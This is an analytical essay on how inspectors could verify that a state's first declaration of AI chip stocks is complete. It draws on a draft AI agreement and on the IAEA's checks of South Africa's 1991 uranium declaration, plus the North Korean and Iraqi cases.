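# Verifying the completeness of first national declarations of AI chip stocks

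## What is a first declaration of AI chips, and what would make it complete?

A first declaration of AI chips, or baseline declaration, is a state's initial statement of the AI chips it holds on a fixed date, the declaration date. All later accounting under an agreement would start from it. AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, are processors for the calculations that train and run AI models. No agreement now in force requires such a declaration, but an agreement to limit or monitor AI computing would probably begin with one, as older arms control treaties did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites two precedents. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships and tonnage, and under the START I treaty of 1991 the United States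 and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their declared strategic arms.

An inspectorate (the international or bilateral body that checks the declaration) can visit the declared sites and count the chips there, but judging whether the state left anything out is much harder.

Negotiators would count chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to count. Algorithms and trained models are files, which a developer can copy and move unseen. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on chips because they are physical, expensive and specialised, and a developer needs thousands of them for frontier work. They reject the option of registering only new chips, even though new production soon outweighs the existing stock, because they argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. That seems right for an agreement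 that caps training runs, but the absolute number would matter less if the agreement sought only a rough balance between two states' total computing power.

### What a declaration would list

The report by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, contains a draft agreement. The table compares the register in that draft with the entries an inspector would want.

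| Entry | Use to an inspector | In the MIRI draft's register? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Converting a count into computing capacity | Yes |
| Quantity | A number to check on site | Yes |
| Serial number | Matching a chip to its maker's records; catching one chip counted at two sites | Where available |
| Site | Knowing where to go | Yes |
| Interconnect | Knowing which chips can work together as one machine | Yes |
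| Owner | Matching chips to purchase records and company accounts | No |
| Declaration date | Settling which chips in transit belong in the count | No single date, only a filing deadline |

The lack of an owner entry looks like a gap. Sellers keep their records by customer, so an inspector with a list of sites and a list of customers needs a way to match the two. Serial numbers could do this, but the draft requires them only where they exist.

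Other proposals would collect the same facts from chip producers and sellers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a unique ID for each state-of-the-art chip and a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that manufacturers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, whose inspectors would compare the entries with factory output logs, customs papers and purchase data. Such registries work best for chips that are entered at the factory. Chips already in use when a registry opens still have to be located, and the first declaration is where the state says where they are.

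### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares 500,000 chips, and inspectors visit every listed site, read the serial numbers and find all 500,000. The declaration is correct if the chips on it exist and are of the types described, as the inspectors found here. The state may also hold 50,000 chips in an unlisted building, and the inspection has produced no evidence about whether it does. If it does, the declaration is not complete, because completeness means that the state declared everything it should have. More inspections of the same kind would not help, because inspectors choose sites from the list and would find unlisted chips only by luck, for instance if a declared site held more chips than the state listed there.

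The 50,000 missing chips are 9 percent of what this state really holds. That gap would be too large to tolerate under the MIRI draft, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues' report assumes that H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed, and by its arithmetic, 50,000 chips in a single cluster would reach that limit in under six hours.

The terms "correct" and "complete" come from nuclear inspection. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA (2013) says it has both the right and the obligation to verify that declarations under these agreements are correct and complete. In practice, it concentrated on correctness for a long time. Richard Hooper, a former director in its safeguards department, recalled in the IAEA's *Bulletin* (2003)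 that inspectors used to verify what was in a state's initial report and tacitly assume that nothing was missing. That changed in 1991, when the agency's board asked for a check on the completeness of South Africa's report. The check required analysts to stop judging one facility at a time and compare the state's whole declared programme with everything else they knew about it.

### Why an omission persists

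After the first declaration, the accounts record only changes. Write D₀ for the declared stock, A for the chips the state has acquired since and R for those it has exported or destroyed. The stock on the books at any later date is

D = D₀ + A − R.

If the state actually held D₀ + U chips at the start, where U is the undeclared stock, its books will stay U chips too low even if it reports every later purchase and disposal correctly. In the example, a state that then buys 200,000 chips and scraps 30,000 will have 670,000 on its books but hold 720,000.

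Routine accounting would not expose the error. Under the MIRI draft, parties update their registers every 90 days, give notice before they transfer chips and destroy chips only under supervision. A chip that never entered the register could bypass all of these steps. Someone could still find it by accident, for example at a repair shop, which is one more reason to record serial numbers. If an inspector finds an H100 that its maker sold before the declaration date but that is missing from the register, the inspector has evidence of an omission.

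AI chips wear out within years, unlike plutonium, but better algorithms can keep a hidden stock important even as newer chips appear. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. While that continues, the same hidden chips can train a better model each year until they fail.

### How chips come to be missing

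A chip may be missing from a declaration because the government concealed it, did not know about it, or disagrees with the inspectorate about whether it should have been included.

Rival powers worry most about concealment. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A state that conceals chips can also alter the records it hands over, so the evidence against it has to come from a source it does not control, such as a foreign seller or a satellite.

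A government's ignorance of what its country holds is a larger problem for chips than for nuclear material, because chips are ordinary commercial goods. Companies, universities and individuals own them, and some buyers of smuggled chips have good reason to keep quiet. A government that is unaware of some chips can help the inspectorate find them. It can compel owners to report, obtain distributors' sales records, interview data-center technicians and send in the police. But a government that tolerated smuggling may prefer not to ask its companies where their chips came from, which blurs the line between ignorance and concealment.

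Disputes over what counts begin with the definition of an AI chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat defining the relevant chips as the first step towards any registry. The MIRI draft also covers hardware that was not designed for AI but could be repurposed for it, and it leaves the exact definition to an annex that nobody has written. MIRI concedes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. States are also likely to disagree about broken chips. Under the draft, these count as working chips until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction, but a state under a vaguer text might leave them out in good faith.

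Location raises the same problem. The MIRI duty covers clusters within a party's jurisdiction. IAEA agreements also cover nuclear material under a state's control anywhere, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). If a company keeps its chips in a data center abroad, a loosely worded agreement could lead both the company's home state and the host state to list them, or neither.

Inspectors who find 3,000 unlisted chips in a warehouse can't tell from the find alone whether the state hid them, didn't know about them, or misread an ambiguous rule. A state that hid them will presumably claim ignorance or ambiguity. Defining terms carefully before the declaration date would at least remove the second excuse.

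### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a bare count is a poor guide to what a state can do with them. Analysts convert counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Public estimates usually compare chips by their peak 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues instead use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

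A hypothetical chip that performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 800 × 16 = 12,800. Dividing by 15,824, the TPP of an H100, gives about 0.81 H100e. A state with 300,000 H100s and 200,000 of these slower chips holds 500,000 chips, or about 462,000 H100e.

The number format used to compare chips can change the total considerably. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the hypothetical chip gained no speed from the shorter format, it would be worth 0.81 H100e by 16-bit speed but only 0.40 by 8-bit speed, and the total for the 200,000 slower chips would fall from about 162,000 H100e to 81,000. A declaration in H100e alone would be hard to check. Inspectors need the types and quantities of chips, which they can convert to H100e themselves.

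### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft, from November 2025, shows what a reporting duty might look like in a treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Each party would gather its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The duty would apply to any group with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity, or more memory than 16 H100s have, if the chips share a location, communicate over fast links or work together on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft describes its thresholds as best guesses.

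Smaller groups of chips may stay off the register. A complete declaration under this draft would therefore lawfully omit some chips, and an inspector could not call them undeclared. The IAEA's glossary likewise defines undeclared material as material that a state had a duty to declare and did not.

Scher and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. In domestic discovery, each government finds the clusters within its own borders, including any that small organisations or individuals have not registered. In international verification, the other members check that the government has not overlooked clusters or, more importantly, hidden them. Scher and colleagues rate interviews and other human sources as very useful to a government searching at home for all but the smallest clusters, but only somewhat useful to foreign verifiers. They rate whistleblower programmes the other way round. These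 ratings are judgements that have not been tested, but it is hard to dispute that foreign inspectors cannot rely on a country's police powers when its own authorities are under suspicion.

An audit of the main chip suppliers could plausibly show how many AI chips have been made. It is less likely to show who holds them now, because a chip can change hands after its first sale and the declaring state may itself control some of the producers whose records the auditors need. Some writers expect verification to be fairly easy. The guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) rests on the view that chip production is so concentrated, and so hard to hide, that a supplier audit would settle how many chips exist. Auditors would compare the producers' records with the declared total and add satellite images and electricity data as a precaution.

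MIRI's proposal acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not exist, and it sketches a slower route that begins with communication channels and moves on to annual confidential disclosures, which would include the locations and capacities of data centers. As of late 2026, diplomacy has barely started on that route. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

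### What an inspectorate can report

Inspectors can finish checking whether a declaration is correct, because the list is finite. Finding one hidden warehouse of chips would prove the declaration incomplete, but inspectors can never prove it complete, because undeclared chips could always be somewhere they haven't searched. The IAEA holds that absolute assurance is also impossible for nuclear material, and aims for credible assurance instead.

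The credibility of the assurance depends partly on the state. Hooper thought that inspectors could not address completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, which might include access to people and places that it had no legal duty to provide. The IAEA draws no conclusion where its access is too limited. Some states with little or no nuclear material have a simplified arrangement called the small quantities protocol. According to the IAEA's glossary, the protocol's original text does not require these states to file an initial report or admit inspectors. The agency no longer draws safeguards conclusions for states that still use that text, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

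A chip inspectorate would have to be just as open about the limits of its search. It could describe where it searched, what access it had and which records it compared, and estimate what size of hidden stock it would probably have found. For example, it might conclude that it would very likely have found 50,000 undeclared chips at one site, but might have missed the same number spread over several hundred small sites.

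## How did inspectors judge South Africa's 1991 nuclear declaration?

In 1991 South Africa declared a stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that it had made without international inspection, and the IAEA spent almost two years judging whether the declaration was complete. HEU is uranium that contains at least 20 percent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and South Africa's bombs used uranium with about 80 percent or more. VERTIC (2021), a British research group on treaty verification, calls the case the only practical attempt to verify how much fissile material an enrichment programme had made outside safeguards. Inspectors of a first chip declaration would also arrive after the state had acquired its stock, and would have to work backwards from whatever records and objects remained.

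### The declaration and the request

According to the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had built six nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. Workers melted down the cores and returned the metal to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state nuclear company. The last of it arrived on 6 September 1991, ten days before South Africa's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect. On 30 October the government filed its initial report, which listed the country's nuclear material and facilities as of 30 September.

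The government did not tell the IAEA about the bombs. Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argued that the government had no duty to do so, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies only from the day a state joins.

Other governments had reasons to doubt that South Africa would declare everything. In *South Africa*, an item in a July 1991 daily intelligence brief, CIA analysts wrote that Pretoria had probably not yet decided whether to declare all of its HEU, and they expected it to be reluctant to declare any already in weapon components. In September the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked the agency's director general to verify that the inventory was complete.

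The director general appointed a team of senior safeguards staff, whose first findings appear in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The AEC first offered the operating records of its closed pilot enrichment plant. The team said this was not enough, and the AEC then added the pilot plant's accounts and electricity data, the records of its second enrichment plant, a history of all uranium flows including imports, and its own yearly estimates of missing material.

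### Balancing the uranium

An enrichment plant sorts uranium atoms and does not create or destroy them. Natural uranium, the usual feed, is 0.711 percent U-235. The plant splits it into a small enriched product and a much larger leftover of depleted uranium, called tails. Any U-235 that went in must therefore be in the products, the tails or the losses, such as deposits in pipes and filters:

f·F = h·H + l·L + t·T + losses

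Here F, H, L and T are the masses of feed, HEU, low-enriched uranium and tails, and the lowercase letters are the share of U-235 in each. If South Africa had left some HEU out of its declaration, the feed would have contained more U-235 than the declared products, tails and losses combined.

The team worked out this balance for both enrichment plants. The pilot plant had made all of the country's HEU, between January 1978 and November 1989, along with some low-enriched uranium. The larger "semi-commercial" plant made only low-enriched uranium, for the Koeberg nuclear power station. The IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in both balances without giving their size, and suggested that poor measurement might explain them.

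At the pilot plant, the suspected source of error was the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. The AEC had measured its enriched product about as well as safeguards practice then required, but it had no formal programme for controlling measurements of depleted uranium, which its managers considered almost worthless. Nobody had mixed the contents of the hundreds of tails cylinders to make them uniform, or analysed them accurately. According to Stumpf, the tails held far more U-235 than the HEU did, so a small percentage error in measuring them could exceed the quantity that the inspectors cared about.

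*Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) estimates the plant's output from figures that the AEC had published and a total for the tails from an unnamed source. Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The tails came to 370,643 kg, with an average U-235 content of 0.456 percent. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent, so the plant had extracted 2.55 grams of U-235 for each kilogram of tails, or about 945 kg in all. After allowing for start-up periods and reactor fuel, Cochran estimated that the remaining HEU should contain about 758 kg of U-235.

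The AEC put the standard error of the tails figure at 0.071 percentage points. For 370,643 kg of tails, this amounts to 263 kg of U-235, or 526 kg at two standard errors, the usual 95 percent range. The AEC said publicly that 526 kg was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred from this that between 88 and 105 kg of U-235 was missing from the declared stock, though the lower figure was a guess. He estimated that this was enough for about two bombs.

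Measurement error could explain the gap. If the tails averaged 0.483 percent U-235 instead of 0.456, they would hold an extra 100 kg, and an error of that size is well within the AEC's stated uncertainty. But Cochran noted that a better measurement could just as easily have made the gap larger. He assumed that a South African bomb needed up to 60 kg of 90 percent HEU, and at that rate 526 kg of U-235 would make nine or ten. On these figures, the uncertainty was too large for the balance alone to rule out a hidden stock of several bombs' worth.

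Chip inspectors should probably expect the same trouble with scrapped and returned chips, because owners have little reason to keep good records of hardware they consider worthless.

### Operating records and plant capacity

The team got a better test from the AEC's old records. Comprehensive safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. There were too many to read in full, so the team made random checks for overall consistency and then studied the periods when production had fluctuated.

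The IAEA compared the registers of feed and product with records of transfers between facilities, logs of which parts of the plant had been available, and electricity consumption. To make extra highly enriched uranium secretly, operators would have had to run the plant when the product register showed little output, or draw off more product than they recorded, and then adjust several sets of records to match. The IAEA found the records consistent with each other and with the declared production over the plant's fifteen years.

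Power records were useful because South Africa's enrichment process was energy-intensive, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020), so heavy running should have shown up in them, as it would at a data center. But the records began only in 1980. The plant had produced HEU from January 1978 until a runaway chemical reaction stopped it in August 1979, and did not yield HEU again until July 1981. The records therefore covered all the later production but none of the first nineteen months, which supplied the core of the first bomb, about 55 kg of uranium according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The records also came from the AEC itself, and the IAEA did not report comparing them with the electricity supplier's bills.

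The AEC had supplied almost all the evidence, so the team had to consider forgery. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations published by the US government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recalled taking samples of the records' paper and ink. They said the FBI and agencies in other countries tested the samples, and all confirmed the records' dates. One inspector, who had reconstructed the fifteen years of operations with a hand calculator, never doubted the records because they showed the personal quirks of the people who kept them, which would have been hard to fake. The inspectors were speaking long after the events, but the IAEA's 1993 report confirms that the AEC handed over specimens of original records.

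After the September 1992 report, team members made four more visits, mainly to deal with the pilot plant's discrepancy. They re-examined particular periods of operation and the shutdowns between them. The AEC gave them technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's gas mixture and building materials. If the balance leaves out such losses, uranium appears to be missing. The new information reduced the discrepancy substantially, and in September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's products and tails were consistent with its feed. The IAEA did not publish the size of the remaining discrepancy.

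Some of the uranium was in waste. The former inspectors in the PNNL conversations described thousands of waste drums on a hill infested with cobras. Nobody could draw a properly random sample because some drums, such as the last one in the last row, were so hard to reach, so the inspectors settled for a rough estimate.

The team also asked how much HEU the pilot plant could have made. Operating records matter here because the plant made HEU for only part of its life. By Cochran's reconstruction, it spent 27 of roughly 181 months being completed, 25 building up to the right enrichment level, 8 shut down and 6 making reactor fuel, which left about 115 for HEU. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the plant could have made about 60 kg of 90 percent HEU a year if it had made nothing else. Over 115 months, that rate would give about 580 kg. The Institute thought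 the plant actually made only about 400 kg of uranium enriched above 80 percent, because chemical and mechanical problems kept it below its design output and some of its work went into reactor fuel. Cochran, working from the tails, put the stock at the equivalent of 735 kg of 90 percent HEU. Part of the gap arises because Cochran converted less enriched material into its 90 percent equivalent, but outsiders could not settle the figure.

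The IAEA's team had many thousands of operating records, which outsiders lacked, and concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. This seems to be the strongest evidence that the declaration was complete, because an estimate of capacity depends much less on the badly measured tails. The estimate would still have been wrong if the AEC had falsified its operating logs well enough to deceive both the inspectors and the laboratories.

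In 1981 the AEC had imported low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel, and this uranium was not under safeguards. The pilot plant could have produced more HEU from it than from natural uranium. The team analysed samples in the laboratory and found no evidence that the AEC had fed the imported uranium into the plant.

The semi-commercial plant's balance was still unresolved in September 1993. The team had given it lower priority, which was reasonable for a plant designed to make only low-enriched uranium. Inspectors officially finished checking the correctness of the initial report in 1995, according to Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*.

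### Sites the team chose

The team could not tell from uranium accounts whether South Africa had listed all its facilities, so it also visited places that were not on the list. The government had issued a standing invitation to go, in Stumpf's words, "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and in 1992 the team got into every location it asked to see.

Two of these requests drew on outside information. The team asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert where in 1977 Soviet and American satellites had detected preparations for a nuclear test. It also asked to see the isolated Building 5000 at the AEC's Pelindaba research center. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA had learned of the building from Western intelligence. At both sites, the team took environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material.

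The table compares what the IAEA recorded in 1992 with what the South African government, its officials and later inspections disclosed.

| Item | Account in the 1992 report | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Corrugated-metal building at Vastrap | Air Force store and workshop | In 1987 the weapons programme had put up a corrugated-iron shed over one of its two test shafts |
| Building 5000 | Abandoned general-purpose laboratory for reactor experiments | Scientists had tested a bomb's uranium there by briefly starting a chain reaction |
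| Reactor site near Mossel Bay | Cancelled research reactor; no visit, because no construction had taken place | The government had planned a reactor that could make plutonium and tritium |
| HEU metal | Part of the declared stock | Most of it probably came from the dismantled bombs |

The team reported finding no evidence that anyone had used Vastrap to test nuclear explosives. As far as anyone knows, that was accurate, because South Africa abandoned the site before any test. Yet the inspectors had apparently stood on top of a test shaft without reporting it. They found Building 5000 empty except for some old equipment and waste. The visits gave them reason to believe that no uranium was hidden at either place in 1992, but much less insight into what people had done there fifteen years before.

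### The suppliers' names

The AEC would not identify the foreign suppliers of the natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium it had imported outside safeguards, and it withheld the shipping documents. The team therefore had to rely on the AEC's own records for the imported quantities, which entered the material balance as feed. If the AEC had left an extra shipment out of its books, it could have enriched that uranium without creating a discrepancy between the declared feed and product.

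When the IAEA returned in 1993 to examine the weapons programme, South Africa again put foreign sources of materials and information off limits. Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the IAEA's team, explains that many of the deals had broken international sanctions and that disclosure could have led to prosecutions. South Africa also refused to answer questions about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley believes the team reached sound conclusions despite both restrictions.

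He is probably right about South Africa, because the inspectors could examine the only plant that had made HEU and estimate its limits. A country that buys its AI chips abroad has no such plant, so inspectors would depend heavily on suppliers' records, and a similar refusal would hinder them far more.

### "No evidence" and the disclosure of March 1993

In September 1992, the IAEA reported that its team had found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of nuclear material was incomplete, but it did not say that the inventory was complete. It found the declared amounts consistent with the historical records, allowing for the quality of the accounts and the difficulty of evaluating fifteen years of old data.

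The American government was not satisfied. Early in 1993 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, spoke of "some concerns about the accuracy of South Africa's declaration" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*). A White House report to Congress went further and raised "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance with the treaty. Declassified documents collected in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) show that American analysts disagreed. The intelligence community's Nonproliferation Center was more suspicious than the State Department's analysts, who thought the evidence inconclusive. They judged a secret underground store unlikely and thought that any undeclared HEU had more probably gone abroad.

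On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The inspectors were less surprised than their public report might suggest. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that they had suspected a weapons programme soon after they arrived, because the AEC had declared so much weapon-grade uranium metal. A former inspector in the PNNL conversations also said that nobody would make that much HEU just to fuel one research reactor. The IAEA had kept its suspicions private under its confidentiality rules.

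De Klerk's announcement could have shown the 1992 conclusion on material to be wrong, because the declaration would have been incomplete if the bombs had contained HEU missing from the initial report. The IAEA audited the transfers between the AEC and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. It concluded that Armscor had returned all the HEU and that the metal was under safeguards when the agreement took effect, so the declared stock already included the uranium from the bombs.

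The introduction to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* instead says that production and declaration agreed because previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme was later added. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's 1993 report, which compares the plant's possible output with the amounts in the initial 1991 report.

The list of facilities was also complete, on a narrow legal reading. It left out Armscor's bomb factory, known as the Circle, but South Africa had to declare only the nuclear facilities that existed when the agreement took effect. By then, Armscor had decontaminated the factory and sent its uranium-casting equipment to the AEC.

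South Africa thus appears to have declared all its material but left out much of its history. The General Conference had asked about installations and material, and the IAEA answered that question. A state could likewise make a complete declaration of its chips without disclosing the models it had trained on them or the smugglers who had supplied them.

Still, knowing the history helps inspectors check the material. Until March 1993 the team had only the AEC's side of the HEU transfers. Afterwards it could compare the AEC's accounts with Armscor's dismantling records. South Africa's silence had delayed this check by more than a year. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Stumpf attributed the silence partly to the government's fear of confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

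### Missing records of the weapons programme

Many of the weapons programme's documents were gone by the time the team could ask about the bombs. De Klerk had ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993, and officials finished the day before the speech to parliament. Armscor and the AEC had also never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal, and nobody had documented the dismantling of the first device.

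Some damaged components had survived, along with log books of how each finished weapon had been built. The inspectors matched the identification numbers on the components to the log books and to handwritten lists from the dismantling.

The IAEA's wording reflects the difference in the evidence. Its audit indicated that "all" of the HEU supplied to the weapons programme had been returned. For natural and depleted uranium, the agency reported only that it had no indication that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for.

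Nobody can now repeat the weapons part of the investigation. The team recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining archive after three months, since the papers could have helped someone else build a bomb. The IAEA then lost most of its own files from the 1993 visits. Kelley writes that some turned up in 2008 and that a clerk destroyed them the following year. His first lesson for future inspectors, in the 2023 paper, is that nobody should destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analyzed. A chip inspectorate would find this easier to follow, since keeping old invoices and serial numbers would not help anyone make a weapon.

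### The broader conclusion of 2010

The 1992 and 1993 reports dealt with a particular inventory and a dismantled programme. The IAEA also makes a more ambitious finding, called the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

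The IAEA draws this broader conclusion only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. The protocol is voluntary and gives inspectors more power to ask questions and visit suspicious places. South Africa adopted one in September 2002, according to the Belfer Center. The IAEA first listed the country among the states with a broader conclusion in its statement for 2010, nineteen years after South Africa's initial report.

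By then the remaining technical work was minor. Kelley notes that inspectors were still working out what some HEU waste contained in 2012, two years after the period the broader conclusion covered. He regards this as an accounting problem, not a sign that anyone feared a revival of the weapons programme. Richelson writes that no evidence has emerged since the end of apartheid that the 1991 declaration was deceptive.

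## What happened when other first declarations were tested?

South Africa had kept its old records and let inspectors go almost anywhere. North Korea, Iraq and Syria, which also had to make first declarations to international inspectors, were much less open. Inspectors found evidence that all three had left something out, but struggled to establish how much.

### North Korea: plutonium that did not match its waste

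North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it filed its initial report on 4 May. Before then, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the IAEA had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly. North Korea now listed a larger reactor of its own, two more under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from damaged fuel rods in one operation in 1990.

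The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, which both carry traces of their history. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium consists of heavier isotopes. One of them, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then indicates when someone separated the plutonium. Waste from the same operation should indicate the same fuel and date.

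By July 1992 the results no longer matched North Korea's account. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and that the plutonium and waste could not both have come from the single declared operation. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the director general, compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves that did not make a pair. The mismatch implied that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen.

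The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing, because the ratio of isotopes does not depend on the amount. To estimate the quantity, they needed the rest of the waste. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Five kilograms would therefore leave about 1,000 cubic metres to hide.

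Satellite images from the United States suggested two hiding places at the Yongbyon nuclear center. IAEA officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Images taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since concealed. The other site had the layout of a waste store, but someone had covered it with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

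North Korea refused to let the agency take samples at either site. It argued that both were military, and it objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allowed if the state's own information was inadequate. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of the agreement.

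The fuel still in the reactor offered another way to reconstruct the reactor's history. The agency proposed unloading it in an order that would preserve the evidence. In May 1994 North Korea instead unloaded it so hastily that, in Fischer's account, analysing that history became virtually impossible. A deal with the United States that October put off access to the suspected waste stores for at least five years. In 2022 the agency still could not verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete (IAEA, 2022). It had not had access to any site in the country since April 2009, according to an agency statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

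The IAEA has almost stopped using special inspections. Kelley counts only two cases, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has in practice forfeited the right, because demanding one could set off a major crisis. The agency prefers "transparency visits", which both sides can call voluntary. A chip agreement might provide for challenge inspections, meaning inspections of undeclared or suspect sites at the request of the inspectorate or another state. Inspectors would probably need to make such requests routinely from the start, so that a request did not amount to an accusation.

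### Iraq: missiles counted from the supplier's records

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to verify the declaration. Iraq secretly kept two-thirds of its operational force of banned missiles. In August the Council demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure", and Iraq later submitted several documents under that title. UNSCOM judged in *Disarmament* (1999) that none of Iraq's disclosures had ever been complete.

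UNSCOM tested them with a simple balance:

remaining = acquired − used − destroyed

UNSCOM had the most success with imported Scud-type missiles. The Soviet Union had delivered 819, and UNSCOM obtained data on the deliveries and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. It found no evidence of a second supplier. The table gives Iraq's account of what happened to the missiles.

| Fate of the missiles | Number | UNSCOM's evidence |
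|---|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Iran-Iraq War, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for nearly all firings |
| Supervised destruction, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
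| Secret destruction by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; engine remains from 83 |
| Total | 819 | |

In November 1997 the commission's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles were "effectively accounted for". The evidence was strongest for the 131 missiles whose destruction inspectors had watched or whose engine remains they had dug up. For the other 688, inspectors relied on Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some of the firings.

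After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons, recovered an internal Iraqi account that the UN had reportedly never seen. It listed all 819 missiles by serial number. Iraqi staff had traced 816 of them, and the group considered two of the other three still unresolved. Yet Iraq's official declaration of what it had secretly destroyed seems to have been based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, not on matching serial numbers. A chip inspectorate should therefore ask what happened to each chip, by serial number, because a total alone may be based on witnesses' memories.

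UNSCOM did much worse with the missiles Iraq had tried to build itself. Iraq had obtained airframe parts from so many sources that the commission gave up trying to balance them. It concentrated on engines and guidance instruments, hoping that firm figures for these critical parts would make the other gaps less important. Most, but not all, of the main suppliers' governments helped, and UNSCOM never established a reliable balance even for the engines. It also could not find any remains of seven Iraqi-made missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed.

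### Growth medium and the biological programme

Iraq denied having any biological weapons programme from April 1991 until July 1995. UNSCOM had no declared weapons to count, so it looked at materials a programme would have consumed, including growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Hospitals use it too, but Iraq could not explain what had happened to a very large quantity, which Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put at 17 tonnes.

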